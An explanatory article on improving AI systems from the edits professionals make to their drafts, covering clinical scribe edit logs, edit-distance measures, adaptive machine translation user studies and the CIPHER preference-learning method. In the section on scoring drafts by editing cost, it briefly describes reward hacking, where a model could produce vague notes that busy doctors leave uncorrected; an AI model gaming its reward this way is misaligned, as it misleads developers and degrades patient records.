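# Learning from the edits professionals make to AI drafts

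## What an edit log records and how a system can learn from it

Learning from edits means improving an AI system with the corrections people make to its output. A language model (a program trained on a very large body of text to produce more of it) drafts a translation, a letter, a doctor's note or a few lines of code. A person edits the draft and uses the result. If the software keeps both versions, the difference between them is evidence about what the model got wrong, or at least about what this person wanted instead. Researchers call such evidence implicit feedback because it comes from people's ordinary work rather than from ratings they were asked to give.

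Professionals' edits are attractive to learn from because translators, clinicians and programmers already correct AI drafts every day, and they know their subject better than most people a developer could hire to grade text. But they edit to finish a job, not to teach a model. They rarely write down their reasons, and they sometimes have information the model had no access to. What a system can learn therefore depends heavily on what the software stores and how the developer interprets the edits.

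### One draft through the loop

The draft is the text the system produces before anyone changes it. An edit pair is a draft and the version the person finally used. An edit log stores edit pairs, along with the inputs the system received for each draft.

Suppose a doctor sees a patient about a sore knee while running an AI scribe, software that records and transcribes the conversation and drafts the clinical note from the transcript. One line of the draft reads "Patient reports mild pain". The doctor changes it to "Patient denies pain" (in medical notes, "denies" means that the patient said no) and signs the note. The software stores the draft and the edited version as a pair. Later, perhaps the same night or perhaps after three months, the developer uses the accumulated log to update the system. The updated system drafts the note for the next patient with a sore knee, and the doctor edits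 that draft too.

An invented record of this edit might look as follows.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Input | Transcript of the visit, including the patient's words "It was a bit sore last week, but there's no pain now" |
| Model version | Scribe model 4.1 |
| Draft | Patient reports mild pain |
| Final text | Patient denies pain |
| Time | Draft shown at 10:42:05, note signed at 10:43:31 |
| User | Clinician 017 |

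Without the input, nobody can tell whether the model could have done better, though a developer might want to drop it because it is bulky and, in medicine, private. Here the transcript supports the doctor's change, so this is a grounded edit. If the patient had mentioned the improvement in the corridor after the recording stopped, the same two lines would form an ungrounded edit, one that rests on something only the doctor knew. Akhlaghi, Freeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, used transcripts to make this check at a Melbourne hospital. Of 195 additions that doctors made to the history of the patient's complaint, 37 had no counterpart in the transcripts. The model version also matters, because a newer model may no longer make the mistakes that fill an old log.

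*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop as a protocol. In each round, the model receives a context and responds, the user edits the response, and the system receives a penalty equal to the amount of editing. The aim is to keep the total penalty low over all the rounds. The context can include more than the user's request, such as the document on the screen or the user's calendar. A draft that the user leaves alone counts as an "empty edit" with a penalty of zero.

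### How much of the editing a log keeps

The most basic kind of log keeps only the draft and the final text, but software can still work out a list of changes afterwards. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, had only the AI drafts and finished versions of 314 sections of clinical notes. They ran a diff algorithm, which programmers use to compare two versions of a file, and found 556 insertions, 393 deletions and 855 replacements.

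Such a list reconstructs a short series of changes that would turn one text into the other, which may not be the changes the doctor actually made. Tracked changes record the actual insertions and deletions with a name and time for each, which helps when several people work on one text. Neither kind of list shows which changes belong together. *Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026) proposes grouping changes by intention, and defines one edit as the smallest change that can be explained by a single purpose of the clinician. A language model does the grouping, so even counting the edits involves a guess about what the doctor intended.

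A keystroke log records each step of the writing. For *CoAuthor*, Lee, Liang and Yang (2022) logged 1,445 sessions in which 63 paid writers produced stories and essays with GPT-3, a model now several generations old. Pressing the tab key brought up five suggestions. The editor recorded events such as moving the cursor, opening the suggestions, choosing one or dismissing them all, and stored each with a name, a time and a snapshot of the text. Lee and colleagues wanted this detail because they distrusted judging a system's usefulness by how much of its text survives, since a writer can use an idea from a suggestion without keeping its words. As a rough test, they looked for new names of people and places. In the stories, 13% of accepted suggestions introduced one, and writers later reused a fifth of those names.

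A more recent study shows what the order and timing of edits can add. *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Da Silva, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) analysed 869 keystroke logs, containing 236,033 edits, from people revising the abstracts of computer science papers. It divided each log into bursts, which ended when the writer paused for more than two seconds or jumped elsewhere in the text, and sorted them by what the writer was doing. When editors with at least a master's degree learned that an abstract came from an AI, the share of their bursts spent restructuring fell by about 16 percentage points, and the share spent swapping words in place rose by about 19. Comparing the draft with the final text would show some of this, but not the pauses or the backtracking. Keystroke logs are more intrusive, though, because they also keep what the writer deleted, such as a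 suspicion that a doctor typed and removed before signing.

Even a detailed edit log can't capture changes made after the text leaves the program that drafted it. Notes from AI scribes often leave by copy and paste. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in dentistry and wider healthcare, describes a comparison in which most products required copying and pasting into the hospital's record system. In *Evaluation of Socio‐Technical Mechanisms Shaping AI Scribe Documentation Failures*, one clinician refuses to copy a full note across before making it fit the group's format, and another complains about having to copy the sections separately. If a clinician deletes a section by not copying it, the scribe may not record that either. The scribe's maker then has only the draft, and the hospital has only the final text. Worse, software that treats the copied text as final will record that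 nothing changed, so a draft the doctor went on to rewrite will look as if it needed no edits.

In the study by Akhlaghi and colleagues, the drafts were in the scribe software and the final notes were in the hospital record. Their ethics committee required a marker line at the start and end of each AI-generated note, and one researcher used these lines to extract the final versions of 248 notes by hand. A second researcher repeated a tenth of the work and found no discrepancies, but no product could rely on this much manual work every day. The team also had no record of the editing itself, so they estimated how long the doctors had spent on their changes by assuming a typing speed of 52 words a minute.

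### Counting the edits

Edit distance, the usual measure of how much somebody changed a draft, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns it into the final text. These can be counted in characters, words, or tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The measure is often called Levenshtein distance, after Vladimir Levenshtein, who described it in 1965.

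Changing "Patient reports mild pain" to "Patient denies pain" takes at least two word edits, replacing "reports" with "denies" and deleting "mild", so the distance in words is 2. Longer texts tend to collect more edits, so people usually divide the distance by length. Misra and colleagues divide by the length of the draft, here four words, which gives 0.5. The scribe vendor in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) divided by the length of the final note, here three words, which gives 0.67. Two products' figures for "percentage edited" therefore cannot be compared without knowing what each divided by.

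The score is as high as 0.5 only because the example is four words long. In a 168-word note, the median draft length in the Melbourne study, the same correction would score about 0.01, even though it would still change the record from pain to no pain. Guo and colleagues describe a real type of case in which inserting one word, so that "due to" becomes "likely due to", changes a diagnosis from settled to probable. Conversely, turning a paragraph into bullet points and reordering them can produce a large distance without changing any facts.

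Several researchers have looked for better measures of editing effort. *Assessing Human Editing Effort on LLM-Generated Texts via Compression-Based Edit Distance* (2024) proposes one based on file compression, which counts moving or reusing a whole passage as one operation instead of dozens. It reports that this measure matches editing time more closely than traditional measures do. Fang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *MindCopilot*, found no such advantage when they tried a compression measure on the CoAuthor logs. Its correlation with editing time was 0.582, compared with 0.587 for plain Levenshtein distance. Their own measure, which reached 0.686, uses a language model to weight each change by how much thought it demands, so correcting an experiment's temperature from 273 K to 298 K counts for far more than fixing a typo of the same size.

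That is an improvement, but a correlation of 0.686 still leaves more than half of the variation in editing time unexplained. Editing time is also an imperfect measure of how much an error matters, because a doctor can correct a dangerous one in two seconds.

### Three readings of one edit pair

A developer can draw three lessons from the stored pair about the knee. Misra and colleagues point out that researchers have mostly studied these lessons separately.

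The boldest approach is to treat the final text as the correct answer. For example, the model would learn that the right line for a given transcript was "Patient denies pain". Training on such answers is called supervised fine-tuning, and it makes the model more likely to produce the edited version for similar inputs. This uses everything the person wrote, but it also treats all of it as correct. People in a hurry fix only the worst sentence, so the model learns the problems they left in along with the correction.

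A more cautious interpretation is only that the final text is better than the draft, not that it is good. This suits users who correct a little at a time. The two texts form a preference pair, and training raises the probability of the edited version relative to the original. An untouched draft provides no training signal because there is no second version to compare it with. If the final text is treated as a model answer instead, the same untouched draft counts as a full endorsement, even if the user did not read it closely.

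Finally, the developer can ignore the wording and keep only the amount of editing as a cost, in this case 0.5. The negative of this cost is a reward, a number that scores an output. The model writes new drafts, and training favours those with higher rewards. No person has edited these drafts, so a predictor has to estimate how much editing they would need. Misra and colleagues worry that a predictor trained on the log will be unreliable for drafts unlike those in it. They analysed a cautious version of the method theoretically but left it out of their experiments because it was hard to implement.

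Scoring a draft by how much it was edited also discards more information than the other ways of using the log. Two changed commas in a four-word line could count as much as a reversed finding. The score is also open to reward hacking, which means it can improve without any improvement in what it was supposed to measure. For example, a note so vague that no busy doctor bothers to correct it would get an excellent score.

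Ungrounded edits are a problem for all three readings. Jeong and colleagues studied 30,000 patient encounters from a commercial scribe and estimate that more than 45% of the edited notes contain at least one. If the doctor learned about the knee in the corridor, fine-tuning on the final text trains the model to write "denies pain" when nothing in the transcript supports it. Training on a preference pair also encourages this. The cost reading probably does less harm, because it penalises the draft for missing something the model couldn't have known but doesn't give the model a specific invention to imitate.

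### Where the learning is stored

Fine-tuning stores what the system learns from edits in the model's weights, the (often billions of) numbers that determine what the model writes. The lesson then applies to every later draft without adding anything to the prompt. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) lists reasons against fine-tuning separately for each user. It gets expensive with millions of users, it can make the model worse at other tasks, and it can undo safety properties that the developer tested before release. It is also hard to remove the effect of one clinician's edits from the weights.

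They instead favour leaving the model's weights unchanged and putting the lesson in the prompt, the text that the system sends to the model with each request. A language model infers a short description from past edits, such as "prefers bullet points", and the system adds it to later requests. The user can read and correct this description. The inference is the weak point, because one edit about a painful knee is compatible with many rules, and most of them would be wrong for the next patient.

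A system can also keep a library of past examples without inferring anything from them. For each new input, it finds the most similar old cases and shows the model those drafts with their corrections. Gao and colleagues tested this on 200 documents with a simulated user, a language model instructed to edit like a person with given preferences. With five examples at a time, editing fell by about a fifth for summaries and hardly changed for emails. Including old drafts and corrections also made the prompts longer. On the summaries, the language model processed roughly 800,000 tokens, compared with 150,000 without learning. One advantage of a library is that someone can delete a single entry.

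### Edits and paid ratings

Much of the human feedback behind current models comes from people paid to compare answers. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe a careful version of this work in *HelpSteer3-Preference*. Three to five people compared each of more than 40,000 pairs of responses. Each person chose a step on a six-step scale, from one response being much better to the other being much better, and gave a reason in a sentence or two. The project drew on over 6,400 annotators. It kept the three judgements that agreed most closely for each pair, and discarded the pair if even those three differed too much.

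An edit records one person's view, without a reason or a second opinion. But that person has a stake in the result, and Misra and colleagues think this is enough to assume reasonable quality. That seems right for a doctor who must sign the note, but less so for the same doctor at the end of a shift. An edit also supplies the words that should have been there, which a rating does not. Developers can pay annotators for edits too. For *HelpSteer3* (2025), one pool of annotators wrote feedback on model responses and a separate pool edited the responses accordingly. An edit log differs from such a dataset because the editor needed the text.

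Some evidence suggests that feedback is better when people give it while doing the job, even if they rate drafts instead of editing them. In *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), 40 Airbnb support agents rated pairs of drafted replies while handling live cases. Reviewers scored how well the ratings matched what the agents then sent to customers, and agreement was 0.832, compared with 0.635 for ratings made offline. The time needed to update the models fell from three months to weeks. The score probably favours people who rate a case they are handling, so the gap isn't due only to better ratings, but its direction is plausible.

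However, professionals do not much like being asked for ratings. The 31 physicians in the study by Taylor and colleagues had agreed to rate about 20 notes each. Most rated fewer, even though entering a rating took a median of 38 seconds and the team sent repeated reminders. The project collected ratings for 356 of 7,545 notes. The vendor's edit measure should have covered every note with no effort from anyone, but technical problems left it available for only 960, none of them from dermatology or gynaecology. The ratings still included information that the edit counts lacked, because the physicians marked which errors were fabrications by the model and how badly each could have hurt a patient.

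### Learning for one user and learning for all

Developers can use an edit log to improve the system for everyone or to adapt it to one person or group, which is called personalisation. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026) observes that people want different things from the same request, so a generic output leaves some of them with extra editing. Jeong and colleagues separate "global" edits, which reflect what clinicians in general would want, from "personal" ones, such as a liking for bullet points or certain abbreviations. If a developer trains one model on everyone's personal edits, some users may have to undo wording that reflects other users' preferences. The distinction between global and personal edits does not simply match the one between fact and style, because how confident a diagnosis should sound is a clinical matter but can also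 be one doctor's habit.

Besides its cost, fine-tuning may need more data than a single user produces. The median physician in the study by Taylor and colleagues produced 169 notes in two months. At that pace, one physician would need about ten years to produce the 10,000 examples that Misra and colleagues used for the smaller of their two tasks. Fewer might well be enough, but for a single user it looks more practical to store what the system learns in a prompt or a library, which can start from a handful of edits.

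Pooling everyone's edits solves the shortage but introduces a bias. The same 31 physicians produced between 10 and 809 notes each, and the average share of words each physician changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. Unless the developer corrects for this, the preferences that look general in a pooled log will lean towards those of the people who use the tool most and rewrite the most.

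## Machine translation systems that learn from translators' corrections

One person's edits may be too few to retrain a general writing assistant, but a translator who corrects a term on page 2 of a manual may see it again on page 3. Translation software used this repetition long before language models drafted letters or clinical notes. Post-editing means correcting a machine's draft instead of translating from scratch, and organisations already relied on it in the 1980s.

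Translation suits learning from edits unusually well. The translator and the system work from the same source text, so most corrections are based on information the system also has. Translators also tend to work in software that splits a document into segments, usually sentences, and stores each approved translation beside its source. This store, called a translation memory, is almost an edit log, but it usually lacks the machine's draft.

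### Updating the model after every sentence

A developer could collect these corrections for months and then retrain. Online adaptation does it immediately, in a loop that Bertoldi, Simianer and colleagues (2014), in *Online adaptation to post-edits for phrase-based statistical machine translation*, worked out for an older kind of system:

1. The system receives a sentence.
2. It drafts a translation.
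3. The translator corrects the draft and confirms the result.
4. The system updates its model on the source sentence and the confirmed translation, then drafts the next sentence with the updated model.

In a neural system, which translates with a network of learned weights, the update in step 4 is a small piece of ordinary training. If x is the source sentence, y the translator's version and θ the model's weights, then

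θ(new) = θ + η ∇ log p(y | x; θ)

Here p is the probability the model gives to the translator's version, the gradient ∇ is the direction to move the weights that raises that probability fastest, and η sets how far to move them. This is supervised fine-tuning on one example at a time, and the formula does not include the machine's draft.

Each update must change the model enough to keep it from repeating the error in the next sentence, but not so much that one odd sentence could damage what it had already learned. The update also has to finish before the translator is ready for the next draft. In *Incremental Adaptation of NMT for Professional Post-editors*, Domingo, García-Martínez and colleagues (2019) made two updates per sentence, which took 0.45 seconds on average on a server without a graphics processor. Drafting a sentence took another 0.23 seconds.

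The research projects CasMaCat and MateCat had already built adaptive versions of statistical systems, which translate by combining short phrases from a large table. These systems could adapt simply by adding the translator's phrases to a second, local table. Neural systems replaced statistical ones, but researchers at first tested neural adaptation without translators because hiring them was expensive. Instead, they fed the system existing translations as if someone had just typed them.

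Both user studies below measure editing effort with the human-targeted translation edit rate (hTER). This is the fewest edits needed to turn the machine's draft into the translator's final version, divided by the number of words in the final version. Inserting, deleting or replacing a word counts as one edit, as does moving a run of words to another place. An hTER of 35% means roughly one edit for every three words, and lower scores are better.

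### Students correcting patents

*A User-Study on Online Adaptation of Neural Machine Translation to Human Post-Edits* (Karimova, Simianer and Riezler, 2017) was the first study of a neural system that learned from people as they edited. Twenty-nine master's students of translation at Heidelberg University corrected German translations of English patents. They worked only on titles and abstracts, since patent claims are too long and complicated for non-experts. There were eight sessions over five days, each lasting 60 to 90 minutes and covering three to five related patents, about 500 words in all.

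The study compared the adaptive system with the same system with its weights frozen. The developers had first trained the system on about two million sentence pairs from parliamentary debates and news, then on 350,000 from patents, so even the frozen version had been trained on patent text. For each of the 105 documents, which contained 2,209 sentences in total, one student edited the frozen system's drafts and a different student edited the adaptive system's. The students could use dictionaries and Wikipedia but not sites that search translated texts, where they might have found the official German version.

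Karimova and colleagues then used a statistical model to estimate the effect of adaptation, allowing for differences between students, sentences and days. Two of the rows below use BLEU, which scores a text from 0 to 100 by how many short word sequences it shares with a reference translation, here the German text of the granted patent.

| Measure | Frozen system | Change with adaptation |
|---|---|---|
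| hTER | 35.5% | −5.0 points |
| Keystrokes and clicks per sentence | 73 | −12 |
| Student's rating of the draft, 0 to 100 | 44 | +6 |
| Editing time per character | 812 ms | −30 ms, not significant |
| BLEU of the draft | 20.8 | +1.8 |
| BLEU of the student's final text | 22.8 | +1.1, not clearly significant |

So the drafts got better and the students changed less. The improvement against the granted patents is small, but it is useful evidence because it doesn't depend on what the students chose to correct, whereas a low hTER alone could mean that an editor had become more tolerant. The students' finished translations hardly differed between the conditions, which is consistent with adaptation saving work without lowering the standard.

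In one of the patents, for a cutting device, the adaptive system first translated "blades" as *Schaufeln*, the blades of a turbine or a shovel. A student changed it to *Klingen*, the blades of a knife, and in the next sentence the system wrote *Klinge*, the right word but in the singular where the source had a plural. In another patent, it translated "image recorder" in the title as *Bildlautsprecher*, literally a picture loudspeaker. After the student corrected this, the system used the student's term in both of the following sentences. But it also translated "endoscope" as *Impedanz*, an electrical quantity, as the frozen system had, because nobody had yet corrected that word.

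### Professional translators and medical equipment

Domingo and colleagues tested whether the gains would hold for three professional translators, who had an average of four years' experience. The translators post-edited from English into Spanish in SDL Trados Studio, the commercial program they used every day. The texts were two documents describing medical equipment, each 150 sentences long, one with about 1,700 words and the other with about 2,700.

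Each translator edited one document with a frozen system and the other with an adaptive one, which started from the same weights and then learned from that translator's corrections. Average hTER was 39.5% with the frozen system and 34.2% with the adaptive one on the first document, and 38.4% and 34.2% on the second. Only the second difference was statistically significant, although BLEU measured against the translators' final versions improved significantly on both documents. With adaptation, editing time per sentence fell from 37.9 to 30.4 seconds on the first document and from 45.8 to 45.1 seconds on the second.

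These averages come from only three translators and two documents, so one side of every comparison came from a single translator. The same person supplied all the adaptive results for the first document and all the frozen results for the second.

Sentence-by-sentence scores for the first document show that the frozen system's drafts needed less and less correction as the work went on, even though the system was not learning. Domingo and colleagues suggest that either the text became easier or the translator got used to the machine's style and changed less of it. If the second explanation is right, some of an adaptive system's apparent improvement may also come from the translator getting used to it. The second document gives better evidence of learning. As it went on, the frozen system's drafts matched the translator's final text less closely, while the adaptive system's held steady or improved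 slightly, with a visible gap from about the thirtieth sentence.

Nobody told the translators which system they were using, but all three correctly identified the adaptive one when asked afterwards. This alone is weak evidence, since three people guessing at random would all be right one time in eight. But they also said that a correction in one segment generally turned up in the next, especially for product names, grammatical structures and word choice, which left them mostly stylistic changes to make.

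The translators also complained that the adaptive system sometimes "forgot" a technical term and got it wrong again, and that it occasionally produced words that do not exist in Spanish. Neural systems build words from fragments, and a wrong combination can look convincing. In *A User Study of the Incremental Learning in NMT*, Domingo, García-Martínez and colleagues (2020) counted these invented words in a follow-up with six translators. On the second document, the frozen system produced eight and the adaptive ones an average of twelve. One was *válvulos* for *válvulas* (valves), an error a tired editor could easily miss.

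### Whether fewer edits meant less time

Companies that pay translators care about time more than hTER, and the evidence that adaptation saves time is much weaker. In the patent study, editing time was 3.7% lower with adaptation, a difference that could easily have been chance. With practice, the students took about 236 milliseconds less per character on the fifth day than on the first, nearly eight times the estimated saving from adaptation.

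Karimova and colleagues note that sentences with a lower hTER also took less time to edit, and see this as a sign that reduced effort and reduced time go together. They rightly avoid calling the link directly causal. Easy sentences need few changes and are quick to read, so the correlation would exist even if adaptation saved no time. Adaptation may also remove the quickest corrections. Replacing *Schaufeln* with *Klingen* for the tenth time is much faster than working out what a garbled clause should mean.

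The 2020 follow-up reports times for each translator, so readers can check the effect of practice. It used the same two documents, and everyone edited them in the same order. The first three participants appear to be the original three, since their assignments and several of their times match. The times are in seconds per sentence, apparently adjusted for the longer sentences in the second document.

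| Translator | Document 1, edited first | Document 2, edited second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.9 (frozen) | 33.0 (adaptive) |
| 2 | 30.4 (adaptive) | 30.5 (frozen) |
| 3 | 38.0 (frozen) | 27.0 (adaptive) |
| 4 | 47.4 (adaptive) | 37.5 (frozen) |
| 5 | 80.2 (frozen) | 46.7 (adaptive) |
| 6 | 49.7 (adaptive) | 53.7 (frozen) |

Domingo and colleagues conclude that adaptation significantly increased productivity, and five of the six translators were faster with the adaptive system, one of them by only a tenth of a second. But the three who used it second, after practising on the first document, saved an average of 16.5 seconds, while the three who used it first were on average 1.9 seconds slower with it. Translator 2, whose times produced the 7.5-second saving in the 2019 study, worked at the same speed with both systems, so that saving seems to come from comparing a fast translator with two slower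 ones.

If practice helped both groups equally, averaging the two results would cancel out its effect and leave a gain of about seven seconds per sentence. More than half of that gain comes from translator 5, who was extremely slow on the first document. Adaptation probably does save some time, but six people are too few to show how much. The hTER results are firmer. In the follow-up, hTER fell significantly on both documents, from 39.5% to 32.8% and from 36.2% to 34.3%, and two other professional translators judged the finished texts high quality.

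### Repetitive documents

A correction can help only if similar text comes up again. In *The Repetition Rate of Text*, Cettolo, Bertoldi and Federico (2014) tested how closely the gains from adaptation follow repetition. Working within MateCat, they measured the share of distinct sequences of one, two, three and four words that occur more than once within a stretch of 1,000 words, then combined the four shares into a repetition rate between 0 and 1.

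They then compared frozen and adaptive statistical systems on a software document and a European Union legal text, using existing translations in place of live corrections. On the software document, adaptation raised BLEU from 41.4 to 56.3 for French and from 57.5 to 64.6 for Italian. The gains on the legal text were smaller, between 1.5 and 4.8 points. Within a document, more repetitive passages usually gained more, with a correlation of 0.76 for the software document in French and between 0.46 and 0.60 for the legal text in three languages.

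The Italian version of the software document was an exception, with an overall correlation of only 0.05, although the relationship reappeared when Cettolo and colleagues looked at each quarter of the document separately. The English source was identical, so repetition alone can't explain the difference. The Italian system began with much better drafts, which may have left fewer recurring errors to fix.

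Repetition is also concentrated in short stretches of text. The product name "Weblogic" first appeared about two-thirds of the way through the software document, occurred 13 more times in the next hundred segments, and then did not appear again. A system that updated overnight from this translator's corrections would have learned the name too late. The same researchers had found in earlier work that online adaptation brought no significant improvement for texts with little repetition, such as news and TED talks.

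Neither user study compared repetitive texts with varied ones, and both used material that favours adaptation. Karimova and colleagues deliberately grouped similar patents, and equipment manuals repeat the same part names. Longer documents probably help too. When Domingo and colleagues ran their system on 1,500 sentences of similar text, again with existing translations instead of live corrections, the edit rate fell by 10.4 points. In the same test on the two short documents, it fell by 5.5 and 1.1 points. The results for patents and manuals cannot be assumed to carry over to a novel or a set of unrelated emails.

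### How adaptive translation works now

Both ways of storing a correction are in use in 2026, but the newer services that run on large language models mostly retrieve past translations into the prompt instead of changing the model's weights. In a typical service, described in Google Cloud's *Translate text by using adaptive translation*, a customer uploads between five and 30,000 sentence pairs. For each new sentence, the software finds the five most similar source sentences and shows the model their translations. Microsoft offers nearly the same thing, with up to five examples in a request or a stored collection of up to 10,000. When Microsoft (2025) introduced the service, it contrasted this with the older method of training a custom model, which needed more than 10,000 sentence pairs and took a day or longer. Google Cloud's *Custom translations overview* still lists tuned models as an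 option for customers with suitable data.

Translated's products show the change particularly clearly. Its *Adaptive Neural Machine Translation* describes ModernMT, which combined a large general model with a small "foreground" model that changed within milliseconds of each correction. Translated now presents Lara as ModernMT's successor. According to Lara Translate's *Adapt to Translation Memories*, Lara needs no training and adapts as it translates, using examples from the customer's translation memories. Lara also runs inside Matecat, the translation program that grew out of the MateCat project, where it adjusts to corrections as the translator makes them.

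LILT, another translation company, seems to have kept the older approach. It describes fine-tuning a separate model for each collection of a customer's data and updating that model whenever a translator confirms a segment. AWS, the cloud provider that hosts LILT, also refers to real-time fine-tuning on linguists' edits. In LILT's *Instant Translate*, the setting that turns this on is called "in-context learning", which normally means putting examples in the prompt. This name could mislead buyers, and RWS's *Adaptive machine translation* (2026) advises them to ask which mechanism a product uses.

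Some developers store terms instead of whole sentences. Sabo (2026), in *Adaptive CAT-embedded MT for low-memory, low-compute end-user devices*, considers updating weights after every segment impractical on an ordinary translator's computer. Sabo's English–Swedish system runs on a laptop with less than 1 GB of memory. It extracts paired terms from its own draft and from the translator's version, then saves the changed terms in a glossary for later sentences. Unlike the weight update described earlier, this method uses the draft directly. On 5,021 segments about medical technology, supplying a glossary raised BLEU from 35.2 to 45.2. However, the terms came from the same reference translations that Sabo used for scoring, so the test shows that the system can apply the right terms when it has them. Sabo has yet to measure how well the system learns terms from a translator's corrections.

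Retrieval makes a bad correction easy to delete, but a correction helps only when the software finds it. If "blades" next appears in a sentence that is otherwise very different from the corrected one, the search may miss the correction, whereas a weight update affects every later draft. Google's and Microsoft's services also learn from corrections only if someone adds the corrected sentences to the collection, which the online systems did automatically.

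It is hard to say how much editing these methods save today. The two user studies tested small neural networks whose drafts needed an edit for every two or three words. Current models make fewer errors, so adaptation may now matter less for basic accuracy and more for a client's preferred terms and style. Microsoft's guide tells customers to translate sample sentences with and without their examples and compare the results, which is sensible but doesn't measure translators' time.

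Microsoft's own example also shows how a stored correction can mislead. In the guide, a hypothetical healthcare app needs *la médica*, a female doctor, where a generic system writes *el médico*, and one sample pair translates "The doctor is available next Monday" with the feminine form. The English sentence doesn't give the doctor's sex, so a translator who made this change would be relying on knowledge of the clinic. A system that retrieves this ungrounded edit for the next sentence about a doctor may use the feminine form for a man. RWS wants linguists to decide which edits fix real errors and which ones the system should not generalise.

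## CIPHER: a writing assistant that infers preferences from edits

A translation service can reuse a corrected sentence because similar sentences recur. Someone who writes emails or summarises articles seldom needs the same sentence twice, but may want the same style every time. To capture that style without changing the model's weights, Gao and colleagues use the kind of short description introduced earlier. They call the general framework PRELUDE (PREference Learning from User's Direct Edits) and their algorithm for it CIPHER.

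PRELUDE uses the loop described earlier, with edit distance in tokens as the penalty for each round. It also assumes that the user's edits come from a preference that can be described in words but is hidden from the assistant. In each round, the assistant guesses this preference from earlier rounds and writes a draft that follows its guess. The user then edits the draft according to the true preference.

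The preference can differ from round to round because people want different things in different contexts, such as an informal tone for family and a formal one for colleagues. Gao and colleagues also assume that correctly guessing the preference would minimize editing. Some editing may still be needed, since a model can receive the right instruction and follow it badly.

### One round of CIPHER

1. The software turns the new context into a vector, a list of numbers that represents what the text is about, and finds the past contexts with the most similar vectors (one or five of them in the experiments).
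2. It looks up the preference stored with each of these contexts. If there are several, a language model merges them into one short phrase.
3. The model writes a draft, with an instruction to follow this phrase.
4. The user edits the draft or leaves it alone.
5. If the edit distance is above a set threshold, the model receives the draft and the edited text and infers what preference explains the change. Otherwise, CIPHER keeps the phrase from step 2.
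6. The software stores the phrase with the context's vector.

In the experiment, the hidden preference for summaries of Wikipedia articles was "bullet points, parallel structure, brief". One draft about Puerto Plata, a province in the Dominican Republic, was in ordinary paragraphs, and the simulated user turned it into a list with lines such as "Capital: San Felipe de Puerto Plata". Suppose the model infers the preference "concise bullet points" from this edit. CIPHER stores that phrase with the vector for the Puerto Plata article. When the user next wants a summary of an article about a neighbouring province, CIPHER finds the Puerto Plata article, adds the stored phrase to the prompt, and produces a list.

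The user may then change nothing. A model asked to explain the difference between two identical texts would wrongly infer that the user has no preference, when in fact the draft needed no edits because it followed the preference. Step 5 therefore keeps the old phrase when there is little or no editing. CIPHER now has "concise bullet points" stored for both provinces.

The phrases from the actual runs were messier. In round 19 of one run, CIPHER's phrase for a Wikipedia article combined bullet points with "a Narrative Q&A Style". By round 124, the bullet points remained but the Q&A style was gone. It probably came from film reviews, for which the simulated user did want questions and answers. This version of CIPHER merged five past preferences at a time, but by round 19 it had probably seen only about four Wikipedia articles.

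### Results with a simulated user

Gao and colleagues tested CIPHER on two tasks, summarising documents and writing emails from notes, with 200 rounds of each. The documents were split equally among five sources (news, Reddit, Wikipedia, paper abstracts and film reviews), and the notes came from four. GPT-4, now several generations old, wrote the drafts and simulated the user. Each source had its own hidden user preference. For example, the user wanted news summarised as playful stories for young children, and paper abstracts as tweets with emojis. The assistant was not told which source a document came from.

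GPT-4 simulated the user in two stages. It first answered yes or no to whether the draft suited the hidden preference, then edited the draft only if the answer was no. Without the first stage, it edited every draft, even those that already followed the preference.

The table shows the total edit distance in tokens, averaged over three runs.

| Method | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 48,269 | 31,103 |
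| One preference, inferred from the first five rounds | 65,218 | 24,562 |
| One preference, inferred again every round | 57,915 | 26,852 |
| Best CIPHER variant | 32,974 | 8,391 |
| True preference known | 6,573 | 1,851 |

For summaries, learning could reduce the edits by at most 48,269 − 6,573 = 41,696 tokens, and CIPHER reduced them by 15,295, or 37% of that maximum. The average summary still needed about 165 token edits, compared with 241 without learning and 33 with the true preference. For emails, CIPHER reduced the edits by 22,712 tokens out of a possible 29,252, or 78%.

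These shares slightly overstate CIPHER's performance because a different variant was best on each task. The two variants used different programs to turn contexts into vectors. The variant that did best on summaries achieved 72% of the possible gain on emails, while the one that did best on emails achieved only 30% on summaries.

CIPHER's summaries needed less editing than those written with the library of past edits described earlier, which needed 38,560 tokens of edits. CIPHER also processed less than half as many tokens, about 300,000, because its prompts were shorter.

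Learning a single preference for all contexts made summaries worse than learning nothing. Gao and colleagues suggest that a preference pushes the model further towards one style than it would go by default, so a wrong preference takes more editing to fix. For example, a plain paragraph is a tolerable starting point for a children's story, a tweet or a list of bullet points, but a paper abstract summarised as a children's story needs a complete rewrite. The four email preferences conflict less, which is probably why a single preference helped with emails.

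Only about 26% of the past contexts that CIPHER retrieved for emails came from the same source as the new one, and random selection would have given 25%. CIPHER is therefore unlikely to have reduced the editing of emails by recognising which kind it was writing. It may instead have found phrases that suited all four kinds. The rule for untouched drafts would help, because CIPHER stores a phrase again each time a draft written with it is acceptable, and the phrase then turns up in more searches.

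Retrieval mostly worked for summaries. In the best variant, 76% of the retrieved contexts came from the right source. The most common failure was in explaining the edit, where the model often missed that the user wanted short sentences or a story told in the second person ("you"). Merging preferences also lost detail, for example by reducing "second-person narrative" to "narrative".

Part of the difficulty is the test itself. Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples*, point out that "short", "brief" or "concise" appears in four of the five summary preferences, and that others, such as "clear", describe what a model does anyway. The yes-or-no stage also treats a barely acceptable draft the same as a perfect one. When they gave the model different subsets of the true preferences, the accuracy of the preferences correlated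 only moderately with the amount of editing that followed (−0.43). A lower edit distance is therefore weak evidence that CIPHER has correctly inferred the user's preferences.

### Whether people edit like the simulated user

Gao and colleagues used people only to judge summaries that CIPHER produced after it had learned from GPT-4. Seven evaluators, recruited through personal contacts, compared 15 pairs of summaries based on a stated preference. By majority vote, CIPHER's summary beat the one from the library of past edits in 11 pairs. Against summaries written with the true preference, CIPHER's won only about a quarter of the time.

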